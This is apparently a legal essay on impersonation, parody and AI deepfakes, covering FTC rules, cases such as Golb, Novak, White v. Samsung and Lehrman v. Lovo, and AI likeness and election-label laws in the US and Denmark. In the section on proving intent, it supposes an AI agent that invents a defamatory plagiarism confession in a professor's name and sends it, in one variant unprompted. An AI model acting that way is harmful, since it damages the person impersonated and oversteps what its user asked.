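Americans reported losing nearly $1 billion to business impersonators and about $920 million to government impersonators in 2025. All the money the FTC has secured under the rule equals about 4% of that year's total. Victims can also receive less than the amount of a court judgment. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2025) describes proposed orders against two men in a student-loan scheme that falsely advertised government affiliation. The orders carried a judgment of more than $45.9 million, but the men would hand over only their assets.

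The FTC also acts against websites that pose as the agency, usually just by writing to the registrar. By October 2026 registrars had removed 19 of them, including ftc-gov.us, contactftc.com and fttc.us. Two of the earlier ones, usrecoverysystem.com and capitaltraceability.com, do not mention the FTC in the address, so the impersonation must have been on the page itself. A domain-name panel could have done little about those two, because it requires a trademark in the address. Writing to the registrar avoids that requirement, but no judge reviews the request first.

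### The proposal to cover individuals

The FTC's rule covers impersonation of governments and businesses but not of private individuals, so it leaves out a scammer who clones a grandson's voice and asks his grandmother for bail money. On the day it finalized the rule, the FTC proposed extending it to individuals, citing AI-generated deepfakes and voice cloning. It also asked whether to hold companies liable for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, impersonators are using.

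Six commenters had already asked for the extension. AARP, which represents older Americans, called romance scams and fake family emergencies the most insidious kinds of fraud. The recording industry's association described people who posed as musicians' managers. Law students at Rutgers University noticed that the rule did not clearly cover posing as a *former* official, such as a retired tax commissioner. The students and a cable-television association thought a ban on impersonating individuals would not affect comic impressions in film and television.

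The proposal reached a hearing notice in December 2024 and then stalled. It would also have revised the rule's title, according to a summary of the notice in Justia's *Federal Trade Commission December 26, 2024* (2024). The FTC was still using the old title in September 2026, when it asked for comments on a different change, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026). That change concerned online platforms whose advertising systems may be promoting impersonation scams.

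People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposters of all kinds in 2025, so roughly $1.6 billion went to imposters whom the FTC did not count as posing as businesses or governments. The rule may still cover some of them, such as fake technical-support callers who claim to work for a software company. Many of the others pose as lovers or relatives, and their victims have to rely on older fraud laws or on the states.

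### Online impersonation as a crime

California made online impersonation a crime in 2011, under section 528.5 of its Penal Code. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant:

- knowingly impersonated another actual person, without that person's consent;
- did so on a website or by other electronic means, which include opening an email or social-media account in the person's name;
- did so credibly, meaning that someone would reasonably believe, or did reasonably believe, that the defendant was that person;
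- acted for the purpose of harming, intimidating, threatening or defrauding someone.

The maximum sentence is a year in county jail and a $1,000 fine, and victims who suffer a loss can sue.

The credibility requirement gives parodists a defence, because an account that no reasonable person would believe is not a crime, even if the parodist hates the target. Texas has a similar law without that requirement. It is an offence there to use someone's name or persona to create a web page without their consent and with intent to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten anyone, so even an obvious parodist has to rely entirely on having had no such intent.

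California's section does not define "harm." If hoping that a politician will lose votes counted as intending harm, any parody that was briefly believable could be a crime. There is also some doubt about whether "another actual person" includes companies, because California's Penal Code generally treats a corporation as a person, but "actual" suggests a human being.

### The scholar's confession

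In *People v. Golb* (2014), New York's highest court had to decide how much harm is enough for criminal impersonation. Raphael Golb, a lawyer, was promoting a theory about the origin of the Dead Sea Scrolls put forward by his father, the historian Norman Golb. He opened email accounts in the names of scholars who disagreed with it. Using one in the name of Lawrence Schiffman, then a professor at New York University, he wrote to Schiffman's students and colleagues, confessing as Schiffman to plagiarising Norman Golb and asking them not to mention it.

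Golb said the emails were satire. A jury convicted him on 30 counts, and the Court of Appeals upheld most of the convictions for criminal impersonation and forgery. New York's impersonation law requires an intent to obtain a benefit or to injure or defraud someone. The judges held that a slight injury does not meet this requirement, but that serious damage to a reputation does. In their view, Golb intended real harm and not just a prank that would cause temporary embarrassment.

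The judges reversed other convictions because opening an account in a scholar's name was not enough to convict Golb if he had done nothing harmful with it. They also struck down part of the state's harassment law, which had made it a crime to communicate in a way likely to cause annoyance or alarm. They found it vague and far too broad, since it would cover a great deal of ordinary rudeness. In 2017 a federal appeals court set aside some of the remaining convictions because the jury had used a broader definition of harm than the one the state's judges later adopted.

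Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman dissented in part. He thought that jailing someone for damaging a reputation revived the crime of libel, which American law had largely abandoned. His objection is strong when readers can see that a critic is speaking. It is weaker for these emails, because Schiffman's colleagues thought he was confessing and so could not consider who was really accusing him.

The emails contained no sign that Schiffman had not written them, and Golb sent them to people who could affect Schiffman's career. If Golb had published the same text on a blog called "The Secret Diary of a Scrolls Professor", it would have been satire that Schiffman had to tolerate.

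### The fake police page and The Onion

In March 2016 Anthony Novak of Parma, Ohio, created a Facebook page with the same name and profile picture as the city's police department. Its slogan was "We no crime." One post advertised police jobs and discouraged minorities from applying, and another invited sex offenders to an event where they could become honorary officers. The page was up for about twelve hours, and around ten people called the police about it.

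The police posted a warning on their real page. Novak copied it onto his own page and deleted comments from readers who pointed out that his page was fake. Officers arrested him under an Ohio law against using a computer to disrupt police work. He spent four days in jail, and a jury later acquitted him.

Novak then sued the city and the officers. In *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022), the Sixth Circuit ruled against him because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Mocking the police is plainly protected speech, but no earlier case had settled whether copying the warning and deleting the comments was also protected. The court therefore held that the officers could reasonably have believed it was not. It did not need to decide whether the page was lawful parody.

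The Onion, a satirical newspaper, filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that parody works "by tricking people into thinking that it is real" for a moment, before the reader sees the joke and the original looks foolish, and that a warning at the top prevents this. It added that the law should judge parody by what a reasonable reader would understand, and that a reasonable reader does not need a label. It also noted that foreign news agencies had republished Onion stories as fact, including one that named Kim Jong-un the sexiest man alive. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

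The brief is persuasive about disclaimers, but it fits Novak's page a little less well than it fits The Onion. The Onion copies the style of newspapers but publishes under its own name, so a reader who doubts a story can check the masthead. Novak's page carried the department's name, so his readers had only the absurdity of the posts to go on, and some were evidently unsure.

Intent can be hard to judge, as with the comments Novak deleted. He said they spoiled the joke, but someone who wanted the public to keep believing the page was real would have deleted them too.

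### Seizing counterfeit newspapers

On 4 September 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it was seizing 32 domain names used in a Russian government influence campaign known as Doppelganger. Some led to copies of real news sites, such as washingtonpost.pm, which had the design of *The Washington Post* and carried articles written to weaken support for Ukraine. The department said the operators had also bought social-media advertisements, some made with AI tools.

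American law has no general ban on publishing false news, and such a ban would probably be unconstitutional. Prosecutors instead used money-laundering law, because the operators had paid for the domains from abroad, and the criminal law against trademark counterfeiting, which forbids knowingly using a fake version of a registered mark in trading goods or services.

This is hard to reconcile with the Koch Industries ruling, in which the court declined to apply trademark law to a political hoax. The Doppelganger pages were also political and not obviously selling anything. One difference is that a newspaper's service is news, so a fake newspaper offers a counterfeit of that service. Another is that a judge can approve a seizure on probable cause after hearing only from the government, and the Russian firms were unlikely to come to an American court to argue that their speech was non-commercial.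 An American satirist who cloned a newspaper might raise that argument and win.

Trademark law also applied only to the pages that copied an existing name. Other seized domains belonged to news outlets that the campaign had invented. Their articles could be just as false, but they didn't copy any newspaper's mark.

### Proving intent when a model wrote the words

All of these rules except the FTC's power to obtain refunds depend on what someone knew or wanted. Courts usually infer that from the person's choices, such as Golb's choice of what Schiffman would confess to and who would read the confession. The Doppelganger investigators had better evidence, the operators' own planning documents, and drew on it in their court filing.

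Suppose a student who resents her professor tells an AI agent to write something funny in his name and send it to the department. The agent invents a confession of plagiarism and sends it before she reads it. She knew that it would write as the professor, but she did not choose the accusation, and to convict her in California a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she acted in order to harm someone. The word "funny" in her instruction is good evidence for the defence, although a student who wanted to ruin him could have typed it to create that evidence.

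An instruction to make the page convincing is also ambiguous, because an honest parodist would want the same thing, as The Onion's brief explains. The case is even weaker if the agent impersonates the professor without being asked, because California's law requires a person to have done it knowingly, and an AI agent is not a person the state can charge.

AI can also make the prosecutor's job easier. Golb wrote his own emails and did not have to explain their purpose to anyone. Someone who uses a chatbot has to describe the aim, and the company that runs it may keep a record that investigators can obtain. A prompt like "Write to his dean so that he gets fired" would settle the question of intent. But a model that runs on the user's own computer leaves no such record with a company, and careful users will learn to phrase their prompts vaguely.

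As with a copied web page, the best remaining evidence is what else the person did, such as choosing who received the text or answering replies in the professor's name. A person who meant a joke will normally admit it once somebody believes the text. This evidence is weaker if the agent also chose the recipients and answered the replies.

The FTC's approach handles this better, because a business whose chatbot claims to be a bank's fraud department can owe refunds regardless of intent. The business may also face penalties if complaints have been arriving for a month, since those circumstances imply that it knew. PRIA's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams* describes a petition to make knowledge a requirement for every violation, on which the FTC took comments until February 2025. That change would remove the advantage of the current approach. It would do little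 for satirists, since the rule already doesn't cover their non-commercial work, but it would help companies that avoid finding out what their software tells people.

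## Rights in a person's face, voice and name

Copying a person's face or voice can be unlawful even if nobody believes the copy is real, whereas an email that a student writes as her professor does harm because people believe it. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a television commercial in which one of her former backing singers imitated her after Midler had refused to sing in it. The court held that a company that deliberately imitates a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell something has taken what belongs to the singer, and it did not require Midler to show that viewers were fooled.

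Midler's claim was a version of the right of publicity, which in the United States still comes only from state law. Some lawyers justify the right as protecting the fee a famous person could have charged, and others as protecting people's control over their own identity. The choice matters for parody. Parody rarely deprives a celebrity of a fee, because few celebrities license mockery of themselves, but it often offends their sense of control over their identity.

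### The robot in the blonde wig

Around the same time, Samsung ran magazine advertisements set in the future to suggest that its electronics would last. In one of them, a robot in a blonde wig, evening gown and jewellery stood beside a letter board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the game show where Vanna White turns the letters. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung did not ask White for permission or pay her.

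In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that a robot in a Samsung ad was not White's "likeness" under California's publicity statute. But two of the three judges held that the state's older, judge-made right covers any commercial use of a celebrity's identity, whatever the means. They also let White argue to a jury that readers would think she had endorsed Samsung. They rejected Samsung's parody defense because the ad's joke served to sell video recorders. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

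When the full court declined to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote a dissent that lawyers still cite. He pointed out that the robot called White to mind only because of the game-show set, so the majority had in effect given her ownership of a role that someone else could fill. He also noted that her new right lacked the limits of copyright, which expires, protects particular expression instead of ideas, and allows fair use. His main objection was that nobody can mock famous people without evoking them, so a right against being evoked would let them block mockery too.

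Kozinski's argument is very strong as a defence of parody in general, but a little weaker as a defence of Samsung, which was joking about the durability of its own products and had no particular point to make about White. The robot was plainly not White, but that did not defeat her claim.

Other judges have sided with Kozinski. In 1996 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, considered trading cards that caricatured baseball players, including one of Barry Bonds as "Treasury Bonds". The court found that the cards infringed the players' publicity rights under Oklahoma law but held that the First Amendment protected them, and it said it disagreed with *White*.

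### The transformative test

California's Supreme Court tried to set a general test in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup, an artist, had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, an American comedy trio. The company that owned the dead comedians' publicity rights sued him.

The judges borrowed an idea from copyright law and held that a court must ask whether the celebrity's likeness is raw material for something new or the substance of the work itself. The new element can range from crude lampooning to subtle social criticism. In a close case, the court can also ask whether the work sells mainly because of the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilful, was a literal portrait.

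The test is easy to apply when the artist distorts the subject, but much harder when the copy is realistic. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains. In 2011 a California appeals court considered the video game *Band Hero*, in which players could make lifelike avatars of the band No Doubt perform other groups' songs. The game's makers had added a great deal of their own work, but the court ruled for the band because the avatars were exact copies doing what the band was famous for. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit ruled the same way on realistic avatars of college football players. One judge dissented, arguing that the court should have considered the whole game and not just the avatars.

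Courts have treated film more generously. In 2018 the actress Olivia de Havilland lost her claim over a television drama in which another actress played her. The California judges said that courts had struggled to apply the transformative test to films and television, and they did not hold the drama's realistic portrayal of her against it.

An AI-made satirical video combines the features that divided these courts. Suppose someone generates a video of a lifelike senator apologising to a pothole. The face and voice are as literal as Saderup's drawing, and the satirist has changed only the words and the situation. A judge would find nothing transformed in the face alone but would see obvious satire in the whole clip. Domain-name panels face much the same choice when they decide whether to consider a website's content as well as its address.

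The *Band Hero* ruling suggests a better test: whether the copy does the work that the person is paid to do. A fake No Doubt singing rock songs competes with the band, but a fake senator apologising to potholes isn't doing anything a senator is paid for. Meta's celebrity chatbots would do badly on this test, because a flirtatious imitation of a star that talks to fans for hours looks much like a product the star could license.

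### Two voice actors and their clones

Before 2025, American judges had said little about AI copies of ordinary working people. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025), a federal trial judge in New York ruled on claims by two voice actors who say that a software company sold AI copies of their voices.

According to their complaint, Lovo employees approached Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelance marketplace Fiverr without naming the company. Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that nobody would use his recordings beyond a research project. Sage's contact told her she was reading radio ad test scripts that would stay inside the company. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400.

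The actors later heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Lovo was selling subscribers clones of both actors' voices, Lehrman's as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo told customers they could imitate celebrities only for personal entertainment, but its terms promised them full commercial rights in whatever they generated.

Lovo asked the judge to dismiss the whole case. At this stage, the judge had to assume that the actors' account was true and decide whether the law would then give them a remedy.

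The federal trademark claims mostly failed, although the judge rejected Lovo's simplest arguments. He saw no reason to exclude voices from the Lanham Act when courts already protect a celebrity's image or persona, and he did not think the actors had to be celebrities. But a trademark has to show who is behind a product, and in his view the actors' voices were mainly the service they sold. A customer who chose "Kyle Snow" got a pleasant male voice under an invented name, with no indication that Lehrman had approved it.

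The actors also accused Lovo of false advertising for telling customers it held rights it did not have. That claim failed under federal law but survived under New York's consumer-protection statutes, which cover a wider range of misrepresentations, as Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains. Most of the copyright claims also failed. Copyright in a sound recording covers the recording itself, so an imitation that merely sounds like it does not infringe.

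The actors' strongest claims were under Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without consent. Lovo argued that a recent amendment on digital replicas of dead performers meant the statute no longer covered the living. The judge disagreed, and Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) reports that he treated a voice clone as a recognisable representation of a person's identity. He also rejected Lovo's argument that the actors had missed a one-year deadline to sue, because the model was arguably copying their voices again each time it generated a new clip.

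The contract claims also survived. New York requires some long-lasting agreements to be in writing, and the judge held that the Fiverr messages could satisfy that rule even though Lovo's people had signed with screen names.

Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (right of publicity), calls the opinion a useful map. It shows that changing the name can do little to protect a parody. Selling the clone as "Kyle Snow" made it harder for the actors to prove confusion, but the voice was still Lehrman's. A satirist who gives a cloned politician a joke name has a similar problem, and will have to rely for a defence on the joke itself and on not selling anything.

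### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee was the first American state to rewrite its publicity law to address AI voices. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It defines a voice as any sound that people can readily identify with a particular person, whether it is the real voice or a simulation. That definition can cover a human impressionist's performance as well as a machine's.

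The Act covers more than advertising. Someone who knowingly makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public without permission can be liable, even if nothing is for sale. Anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without authorisation can also be liable. That rule probably covers a voice model built to sound like one singer, but not a general image generator.

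The parody exception treats "comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" as fair use, but only to the extent that the First Amendment already protects the use. It therefore gives a satirist little protection she did not already have. She still has to argue the constitutional question, and a judge will probably turn to cases like the baseball card case. Biographical films have a separate exception, which a film loses if it gives the false impression of being an authentic recording. The text sets no such condition for parody.

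The Act contains no procedure for removing material from the internet. The person copied has to sue and ask a judge to order its removal, although a record company can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. Suing is slow, which gives parodists some protection, because their work usually stays up during the case unless a platform removes it under its own rules.

### The NO FAKES Act

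The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would create the first federal right of this kind. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes it as an intellectual-property right that lets every individual control the use of their voice and visual likeness in digital replicas. Anyone who produced or distributed an unauthorised replica could be liable.

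The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, and LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) records that the committee replaced the original text with an amended version. The House version had not reached a committee vote at that point, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The bill is not law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

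The wording of the parody exception could still change. In the version that senators introduced in April 2025, a replica was lawful if its use was consistent with the public interest in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". This is more generous than Tennessee's wording because it does not depend on the First Amendment. But "bona fide" raises the question of motive, which domain-name panels have found hard to judge from documents alone.

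A bill advanced by the Senate Judiciary Committee would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Under the bill's 2025 version, the person copied, or someone acting for them, would send the platform a notice identifying the replica. The platform would then have to take it down as soon as technically and practically feasible, and use digital fingerprinting (software that recognises copies of a file) to remove matching uploads. A platform that complied would be protected from liability, and the person copied could obtain a subpoena to learn who had posted the replica.

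The bill that the committee approved would carry penalties of up to $750,000 and limit licences for replicas to ten years, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. This limit would protect performers from the industry as well as from strangers. Without it, a young singer could sign away an AI version of her voice for life in her first recording contract.

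The definition of a replica also helps parodists more than the debate suggests. The 2025 version covered only highly realistic computer-made copies, so it would have excluded a cartoon, a puppet or Samsung's robot. That makes the bill much narrower than *White*. It applies to the realistic copies that the transformative test handles worst.

### Denmark's bill

Denmark is taking a similar approach through copyright law. On 8 October 2026 the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill against sharing realistic digital imitations of people's appearance or voice without their consent. The bill would also protect artists against imitations of their performances. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hoped it would take effect at the new year.

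The protection does not depend on fame or commerce. Under an earlier draft, it would last for 50 years after a person's death, the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), noted in January. That draft covered foreigners as well as Danes.

The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) describes the draft as exempting imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports the same basic exception and limit in the October bill.

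According to a Danish parliamentary question recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, Justitia, a Danish think tank that works on free speech, worries that this limit makes it uncertain how much satire the exception protects, because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". The culture ministry has accepted that some caricatures could be unlawful, depending on their content and context, according to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*.

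The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would govern removal. Once someone reports an unlawful imitation, a platform that knows about it and fails to act quickly can lose its protection from liability. Most platforms must also tell the person who posted it why they removed it and provide a way to complain. The satirist can therefore contest the decision, but usually only after the video is gone.

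In February 2026 the European Commission asked Denmark to revise the earlier draft. Preiss (2026), in *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law*, reports that the Commission saw a risk that the draft would breach EU rules and expand platforms' liability, and doubted that intellectual property was the right tool for protecting personal characteristics. That doubt is reasonable, because copyright usually rewards people for making something, and people don't make their own faces. But platforms already know how to enforce copyright, which probably explains much of its appeal to the Danes.

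Stampe's own experience shows that this claim has little to do with whether viewers are confused. Someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She said that even if such a video carried the word "satire" at the end or appeared on a satirical page, she found it a serious violation to see her own body and face manipulated. She admitted that the line would be hard to draw and said the courts would have to decide when satire was only an excuse.

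### One video under five laws

Suppose the Leakmere satirist adds a video to her joke page. In it, a lifelike copy of Larkmere Water's real chief executive, generated by software, sits in an overflowing bath and announces in a clone of the executive's voice that the company will "pause leaks for the holidays". The page is free and has no advertising.

| Law | Does it cover the video? | The satirist's best answer | What happens to the video meanwhile |
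|---|---|---|---|
| California's right of publicity | Probably not under the statute, because she sells nothing; less certain under the judge-made right | The video as a whole is transformative | It stays up unless a judge orders its removal |
| New York's Sections 50 and 51 | Probably not, because she uses it neither for advertising nor for trade | She has no commercial purpose | It stays up unless a judge orders its removal |
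| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Yes, since publishing the voice can be enough | The First Amendment protects satire | It stays up unless a judge orders its removal |
| NO FAKES Act, 2025 version | Yes, as a highly realistic replica | It is bona fide satire | The platform has a strong reason to remove it after a notice |
| Denmark's bill | Yes, as a realistic imitation | It is mainly satire and endangers nobody | The platform decides first, and she can complain |

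She should win on the law under all five, because the bath and the announcement are obviously absurd and the joke is about the company's own record. The five differ mainly in the last column.

The details of the joke would matter more if the executive sat at a desk and calmly announced that the tap water was unsafe. Customers might stop drinking it or buy bottled water, and a Danish court could see a serious danger to them. The word "satire" in a caption would be a poor safeguard, because people often repost a clip without its caption. A visual joke such as an overflowing bath stays in the video when it is reposted. This problem arises more often under election deepfake laws, which rely heavily on labels.

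If the satirist printed the executive's face on a mug, California's statute would apply and the transformative test would matter. A photographic portrait with a small logo would probably fail that test. A drawing of her as a leaking tap would be much more likely to pass, as the depiction of the musicians as half-worms did.

### Property rights and removal before judgment

SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and broadcasters, and the main music industry organisations support the NO FAKES Act. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* calls the committee's vote a major victory for creators after two years of campaigning. In IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026), Mitch Glazier of the Recording Industry Association of America cites a figure that 92% of consumers worry about the effects of AI deepfakes. The figure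 is evidence of worry about deepfakes in general, not of support for this bill or for applying it to satire.

The better argument for the bill is the delay that Lehrman and Sage faced. Their lawyers wrote to Lovo in August 2023. Lovo replied that it had removed both voices, but the actors alleged in September 2024 that the clones were still available. The judge ruled in July 2025, almost two years after the letter, and allowed only part of the case to continue. Few freelancers could wait that long. A federal property right with a removal procedure would let them seek removal from a platform in the first week, wherever they lived.

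The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, opposes the bill because of that same speed. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) says the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, also object. Ground News reports that opponents warn of a "heckler's veto", in which whoever complains decides what others may see. NetChoice has a commercial interest in lighter duties for platforms, but its point about incentives is sound.

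If a platform is 99% sure that a clip is lawful parody, a maximum penalty of $750,000 would still give it an expected cost of $7,500 for keeping the clip up, far more than most clips earn. The platform loses almost nothing by removing the clip. Courts might award much less than the maximum, but even a $5,000 penalty would mean an expected cost of $50 and a reason not to look closely. A parody exception therefore does little for the satirist, because the platform would remove the clip to avoid the risk of misapplying the exception.

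The problem is worse for satire than for most other lawful speech because people lose interest in satire sooner. If a satirist proves that her video about a burst water main was exempt, but gets it back four months after the repair, few people will still want to watch it.

The 2025 version penalized senders of false notices only if they knowingly misrepresented the facts, including whether an exception applied. Those penalties would deter a rival who lied about a clip, but not the person most likely to complain, a chief executive who honestly believed that the bath video was outrageous and not satire.

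Some senators share these concerns. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment objections before the vote, while Alex Padilla noted the bill's demands on platforms. Ground News reports that senators signalled the bill could change before the full Senate votes.

Separating the right from the removal procedure would be useful. A cloned voice that someone sells or uses to ask people for money or passwords could be removed on notice, since the harm is immediate and compensation can usually repair a mistaken removal. A realistic video used for neither purpose could stay up until a judge had reviewed it, unless it was sexual or posed an urgent danger. Under this arrangement, Lehrman and Sage would have had their remedy in the first week because Lovo was selling their voices, while the Danish minister would still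 have had to wait for a court.

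## Labels and disclaimers

Denmark's culture minister said that even the word "satire" at the end of a fake video would not excuse it. Many lawmakers and platforms trust labels more, because an honest parodist, unlike an impersonator, has no lasting reason to hide that the work is a copy. Parodists may add a label by choice, platforms may require one in their terms, and some laws require one, with fines or lawsuits for leaving it out. A single video about Kamala Harris led to disputes over all three kinds of label.

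### The Harris video and California's label

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as "Mr Reagan", published a mock advertisement for Harris, then vice-president and a presidential candidate. In it, an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls put the word "PARODY" in the title, and on YouTube the video also had the site's standard notice that its sounds or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated. Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video the same day without saying it was a parody. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) records that his post drew over 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills on election deepfakes.

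California's AB 2839 applied for 120 days before an election. It covered digital fakes that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record and that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Spoto (2025) notes in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* that people who merely reposted one could be sued too.

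Satire was exempt only if it had a label saying it had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. If the largest caption in a mock advertisement were so big that twelve letters filled the width of the screen, the sentence "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" would need six lines, and a widescreen picture has room for about three. Campaign advertisements often use giant slogans, so faithful parodies of them would often have this problem. Kohls said the label would cover his entire frame.

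Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the bills. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He accepted that a narrow enough labelling rule might be constitutional, and he left one in force, which required audio-only recordings to carry a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the whole statute, including the rule on recordings. He agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting voters from deception but thought it had less restrictive ways to do so. For example, the state could have targeted false statements about when and where to vote, or allowed only candidates who were actually harmed to sue.

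Mendez concluded that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." He found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for genuine recordings. California had argued that Kohls was safe because obvious parody does not look authentic, but the state had earlier told Mendez that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real.

His objection to the size of the label is very strong. The remark about killing the joke is weaker, because Kohls had already labelled his own video and evidently still found it funny. The statute took away his choice of the label's wording, size and placement, and American courts generally presume that speakers make those choices better than governments do.

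The other law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down too, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. The plaintiffs answered the appeal in March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by Kohls's lawyers. The arguments described on that page concern AB 2655. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* lists X, the video platform Rumble and The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, among those defending the ruling.

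### The same video without its label

Minnesota's law has no exception for parody. It criminalizes spreading a deepfake in the run-up to an election without the consent of the person shown and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. To count as a deepfake under the law, the content must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's post.

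In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them both on preliminary questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. Kohls had labelled his video as parody, so in the judges' view it was not a deepfake under the statute and he had no reason to fear enforcement. Franson's repost had no label, and the judges thought the law arguably covered it. She still failed to get an injunction because she had waited sixteen months to ask for one, after voting for the law herself in 2023.

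This reading is much more lenient toward parodists than California's statute was, since a satirist in Minnesota can apparently avoid prosecution with a one-word label of any size. But Kohls's label was attached to his post, and the video was shared without it. Franson risked prosecution and Kohls did not, although they shared the same pictures and cloned voice, because her post lacked the label.

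It seems fair to hold a reposter responsible if she knows that the video is a joke and doesn't say so, but less fair if she saw only Musk's post and believed it. Minnesota's law partly allows for this, since it covers only people who know or reasonably should know that the video is fake. The parodist still can't control whether later viewers see the label.

The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether Minnesota's deepfake law violates the First Amendment. The case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar challenge by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025) reports that a judge denied X an early victory in that challenge because the company had not shown that the law could harm it.

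### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to California's law. It made it an offence to distribute deceptive election media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes. A disclaimer that met strict requirements avoided liability. In a video, it had to stay on screen throughout and be as large as the largest text. An audio recording had to begin and end with a spoken disclaimer. A parodist who altered an existing clip or photograph also had to cite the original.

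The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, sued over Act 191 before it applied to the 2026 elections. O'Brien wanted to post AI-made pictures of the governor holding signs, one reading "Satire and parody require labels". Under the act, that picture would have needed a label in letters as large as those on the sign.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the law down on 30 January, three days before it was due to take effect again, in its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Shanlyn Park agreed with Mendez that a compulsory label would change the satirists' message. She also noted that candidates were unlikely to sue over a fake that helped them, so in practice the law would be used against critics. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satirical commentary. Hawaii's officials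 settled in May, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs.

Montana required disclaimers only on negative political advertisements with AI-made content. In September 2026 a federal judge held that this narrower rule was probably unconstitutional too, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that the judge ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the law. The constitutional problem with compulsory election labels therefore extends beyond comedy.

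These three defeats came from trial courts, so an appeals court could still approve a small, neutral label. That looks unlikely, because appeals from all three states go to the Ninth Circuit, which held in 2024 that even a pure transparency rule must pass the strictest constitutional test if it compels non-commercial speech. Mendez and Park both relied on that ruling, which came in a case that X brought against another California law.

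### The European Union's lighter duty

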